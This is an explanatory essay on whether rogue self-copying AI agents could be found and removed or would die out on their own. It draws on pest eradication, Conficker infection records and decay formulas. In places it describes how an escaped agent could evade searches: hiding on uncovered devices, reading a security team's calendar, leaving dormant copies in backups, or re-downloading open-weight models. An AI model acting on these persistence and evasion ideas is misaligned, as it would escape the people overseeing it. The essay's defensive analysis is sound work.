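When *p* is 0.5, five searches cut the chance of missing the survivor to about 3%. *Estimating detection probability for Burmese Pythons* puts the chance of detecting a python much lower, between 0.0001 and 0.0146, depending on how the researchers measured effort and analysed the results. It would take 204 searches at the higher figure, and about 30,000 at the lower, to bring the chance of missing a lone python below 5%.

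When searches find nothing, the chance that a survivor remains depends on how likely one seemed beforehand, as well as on the chance that the searches missed it. Suppose the searches had a 5% chance of missing a survivor. If defenders thought beforehand that a survivor was 90% likely, finding nothing should lower their estimate to 31%. If they had started at 50%, it should fall to just under 5%.

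On a company's network *p* can be high, because software can examine every machine in a few hours. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and they aren't if the agent is deliberately hiding. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the survivor has moved its notes and harness to a device the search doesn't cover, such as a printer or an employee's own laptop. If it hasn't, each search finds it with probability 0.625. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the formula gives a chance of about 0.1% that ten searches all miss it. The real chance is about 20%, because repeating a search that can't see the device doesn't help. An agent that reads the security team's calendar could be even harder to find, because it could move before each search.

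Defenders can restore some of the independence by using different kinds of search, run by different people at unannounced times. Pest controllers on New Zealand's Kapiti Island used traps, poison and trained dogs to remove possums, so a possum that avoided one method was still at risk from the others. A company could scan its disks, watch its network traffic and measure the power its processors draw. An agent that hides from the disk scan might still show up in the traffic or power readings when it runs.

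Searching everywhere costs so much that pest controllers usually wait until any survivors have bred enough to be noticed, then repeat the campaign. The wait should be shorter for agents. One copy that doubled every 1.6 days would become a thousand in 16 days, and even the cautious copies in the earlier example, which doubled every 8.7 days, would take about three months. But a dormant copy doesn't multiply, so a year with no sign of it would not be evidence that it was gone.

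## Would a population of agents left alone die out?

Defenders who can't find the last few copies of an agent may hope that the copies will die out on their own. The seventh expectation, that escapees dwindle without human support, encourages this hope. That expectation is true of some animals, depending on what people were providing and whether the animals can get it elsewhere.

### After the people leave

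The last 36 inhabitants left St Kilda, off the west coast of Scotland, in 1930. The islands had their own variety of house mouse, which lived in and around the cottages and died out within a few years of the evacuation. In 1932 the islands' owner brought 107 Soay sheep to the main island from a smaller one nearby. Nobody has fed or managed them since. Their numbers swing between roughly 600 and 2,000, and more than half may die in a bad winter, but the population has always recovered.

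Many stray populations shrink without disappearing. Basel, in Switzerland, had about 20,000 street pigeons, and killing roughly 100,000 birds between 1961 and 1985 did not lastingly reduce their number. In 1988 the city began urging people to stop feeding the pigeons, and the flocks that the biologist Daniel Haag-Wackernagel counted shrank by about half in a little over four years. Most of Australia's feral cats, by contrast, live without human food. In 2017 Sarah Legge and colleagues estimated that the bush holds about 1.4 million cats after dry years and 5.6 million after wet ones, compared with 0.7 million around towns, farms and rubbish dumps.

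No agent is as independent as the sheep. Even an agent on a stolen machine relies on the machine's owner to pay for electricity and replace broken parts. But the owner doesn't need to know the agent exists, just as house mice have lived for thousands of years off people who didn't mean to feed them. An agent could therefore lose its operator and still have all the human support it needs.

### Boom and bust

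Some introduced species multiply and then collapse without anyone acting against them. Crested mynas, a kind of starling, escaped in Vancouver in the 1890s and grew to many thousands, but the last ones died in 2003. If such collapses were common, waiting might be a reasonable policy for rogue agents too.

In *Now You See Them, Now You Don't!*, Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) reviewed reports of population crashes among introduced species. They found that ecologists often mentioned these crashes but had documented few well and had rarely tested their causes. They warned that the possibility of a crash doesn't justify doing nothing about an invader.

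Crashes can also seem more common than they are. Researchers usually measure a crash by comparing the highest count with the lowest count after it. If a population stays near 1,000 but each count may be wrong by 30%, one year's count could be 1,300 and a later one 700, an apparent fall of 46%. In *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, Strayer and colleagues (2017) tested this method on simulated data and found that it severely overestimates how often populations crash and how far they fall. They called for large, representative sets of long-term records, which are needed to work out what share of invaders collapse.

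### What would wear agents down?

An agent that nobody hunts could still stop for many ordinary reasons, and others would prevent it from spreading.

| Event | Effect on running copies | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| An owner replaces or resets a machine | The copy on it stops | The new machine may be harder to enter |
| An owner fixes a security flaw | None | Copies can't use that flaw there again |
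| A stolen password or access key expires | Copies that get their inference through it stop | One route closes |
| A copy runs out of money | A copy that pays its way stops or freezes | It can't fund another |
| A provider retires a model | Copies that can't switch models stop | The same |
| Defenders adopt better models | They find more copies | They block more attempts |

Network defenses become a bigger problem for the agent over time. A copy can improve its notes, but its weights stay the same, while companies buy newer models to defend their networks. An agent that had run for two years might face defenders several generations ahead of it. It could avoid this by downloading a newer open-weight model, if it could get the model working and had a machine able to run it.

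In the AI Security Institute's 2025 RepliBench tests, the five best models consistently did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to keep their access to it. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence of what the best ones can do now.

If each copy has the same chance of stopping in any week, and no new copies start, the population declines exponentially:

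*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(−*γt*)

*N*₀ is the number of copies at the start, *t* is the time in weeks and *γ* (gamma) is the weekly rate of loss. The half-life, the time in which half the copies stop, is ln 2 / *γ*. If there are several independent causes of loss, their rates add up. For example, if resets remove copies at 2% a week, expired passwords at 3% and better defences at 1%, then *γ* is 0.06 and the half-life is 11.6 weeks. A million copies take about 20 half-lives to fall to one, or about four and a half years at this rate.

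The loss rates of individual machines also add up when a copy needs several of them. Losing any of the 15 television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's demonstration would have stopped the model. Suppose owners unplug or replace boxes at a rate of 1% a week. A copy that fits on one box then has a half-life of 69 weeks, while a copy spread over 15 has a half-life of less than 5 weeks. An agent could keep spare boxes ready, but it would have to capture more of them.

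### Six years of Conficker

Nobody has measured *γ* for agents. The nearest record comes from Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. It used a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day, where the worm's makers could leave instructions. Defenders predicted the addresses and registered or blocked them first, cutting the makers off from most of the machines. The makers gave up on the worm, but it was still on well over 6 million machines in April 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*.

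The defenders' servers, called sinkholes, logged every infected machine that contacted them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these logs to follow the worm in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Counting the machines was difficult because a home's internet address can change. In Germany it typically changed every day, so one machine could look like seven in a week, while a Dutch household might keep its address for months. The researchers therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour. They then divided that count by each country's number of broadband subscribers.

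Infections followed a similar pattern everywhere. They grew fast, peaked around the end of 2010, and then declined slowly by a nearly constant percentage. In the median country, the rate of decline, *γ*, was 0.009 per week, which is 37% a year or a half-life of about 77 weeks. The decline ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end.

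Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national campaigns in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. Asghari and colleagues expected faster clean-up there, but they found no visible effect on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. The providers may have ignored the worm because its makers could no longer use it. Two North American providers, which ran their own schemes, told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. The finding does not show that such campaigns are useless, since Finland, which had started notifying owners in 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

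In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly infected. Its victims seem to have replaced their computers later than other people. Other malware infects these neglected machines too. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in Conficker's logs, although the overlap was only 6% when the researchers compared the logs day by day. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports Asghari's warning that even a tiny share of the internet's computers amounts to millions. An agent small enough to run on such machines might last longest there.

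### Why numbers may stop falling

A declining population doesn't reach zero if new infections keep arriving from somewhere else. If *I* new copies start each week regardless of how many already exist, the number settles where additions balance losses:

*N* = *I* / *γ*

At Conficker's median rate of loss, 100 new infections a week would keep about 11,000 machines infected indefinitely. The table starts with a million.

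| Years | No new infections | 100 new infections a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 626,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 96,000 | 106,000 |
| 10 | 9,300 | 20,300 |
| 20 | 86 | 11,200 |
| 30 | Fewer than 1 | 11,100 |

The two populations would be hard to tell apart for the first five years, so someone who saw a population fall by 90% might reasonably but wrongly predict extinction.

Something like this may have happened to Conficker. Shrinking by 37% a year, just under a million infected machines in September 2014 should have become about 110,000 by the middle of 2019, but a widely quoted estimate for that year was 500,000. The two figures come from different methods of counting, so the gap may not be real. If it is, one likely cause is reinfection. Another is that owners who looked after their computers had removed the worm early, so a growing share of the infected computers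 were ones that nobody was ever going to clean. Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed* reported in 2015 that Asghari thought the remaining victims "might remain infected forever".

A population of rogue agents could persist even if every line of copies in it eventually died out, as long as new escapes and deliberate releases kept adding agents.

### A worm that can find new routes

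Conficker peaked when it ran out of machines it could infect. Its makers programmed it to spread through a Windows flaw, shared folders with weak passwords, and USB sticks. It couldn't develop other methods, so every computer that people fixed or replaced brought it closer to disappearing.

An AI worm would not have to stay on one kind of machine. The Toronto worm worked out its own ways into machines, and Zhou and Freeman expect a self-copying agent to be able to figure out unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't do. If people replaced their old computers with smart ovens, Conficker would have nothing left to run on, but such an agent might be able to spread to the ovens.

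The decay formula no longer applies if each copy starts more than one other, on average, before it stops. Let *R* be the average number a copy would start if every suitable machine were free. If machines become available again after a copy stops, the population settles at a level that occupies a share 1 − 1/*R* of them. With an *R* of 1.1 and a million suitable machines, copies would occupy about 91,000 indefinitely. With an *R* of 0.9, the population would die out, so a small difference in how well agents spread could decide whether they persist.

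However, Conficker was small and used little power, so a computer could carry it for years without its owner noticing. An agent that carries its own weights is much more likely to slow its machine down, which gives the owner a reason to reset it. Such an agent would probably have more ways to spread than Conficker but also lose copies faster, and nobody knows which would matter more. Ordinary cyberattacks give some reason for optimism. Sourbut estimates that they cost trillions of dollars a year but still considers them largely manageable, because defenders can often find flaws as soon as attackers do and fix them. This may be less true of devices whose makers never issue fixes.

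### Buried seeds

In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried 20 bottles of seeds in Michigan so that later botanists could dig them up and see which seeds still grew. In 2021 researchers planted the contents of one bottle, and some of the seeds sprouted after 142 years underground. Ecologists call the living seeds in soil a seed bank. A seed bank lets a weed come back after a farmer has pulled up every visible plant, so people trying to get rid of some weeds have to keep checking a field for a decade or more.

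Dormant copies of an agent could play the same part. They need no inference, so rising rents and smarter defenders don't affect them while they are stored. They might sit on a forgotten server, on a disk in a drawer or in a company's backups. Backups are especially dangerous because a company that wipes its machines after an attack usually restores its files from backup, and could restore the agent too.

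A seed responds to warmth, water or light, but a stored model runs only if someone or something loads it. An agent could leave behind a small program to start the model on a certain date, but that program would have to be running on a machine that is switched on. Resets and expired payments could then stop it, as they could any other running copy. A copy on a disk in a drawer is safe from these, but it may never be run.

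Even so, a large enough store makes a restart likely. Suppose there are 200 dormant copies, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that someone or something restarts it. The chance of at least one restart within ten years is

1 − 0.999^(200 × 10) = 0.86

The restarted copy would still have to spread, and it might find that owners had fixed all the flaws it knew.

Public archives of open-weight models are an even more durable store. Deleting every rogue copy would not remove the means of making another. An archive also makes it easier for a worm to lie dormant, because a worm that can download its weights again only needs to leave a small program behind. The archive could withdraw the file, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. Similarly, some invasive plants can spread again after being cleared from the countryside, because gardeners and nurseries still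 grow them.

A provider-dependent copy leaves even less behind. Its files could last for decades, but if it restarted after ten years, its accounts would probably be closed and the model it used long retired.

### Are self-copying agents "here to stay"?

Zhou and Freeman advise people to prepare for self-copying agents that are "here to stay", mainly because a population spread over household devices would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

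This shows that such a population would be hard to remove, but not that it would last if people left it alone. The first agents able to run on cheap devices would probably be slow and make many mistakes, so most of the early lines may well die out within months.

But as one line died out, people could start others, and better small models would give each new line a better chance. Similarly, most individual computer viruses fade, but viruses as a whole have been in circulation since the 1980s. The threat therefore seems "here to stay", though there is much less evidence that any particular population of agents would be permanent.

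The advice is also sensible for people who expect a decline, because a decline can be very slow. If agents disappeared at Conficker's median rate, a quarter would still be running three years later. Much of the preparation, such as requiring makers of television boxes to set proper passwords and issue updates, would also protect people from ordinary malware, so little effort would be wasted if the agents died out sooner.
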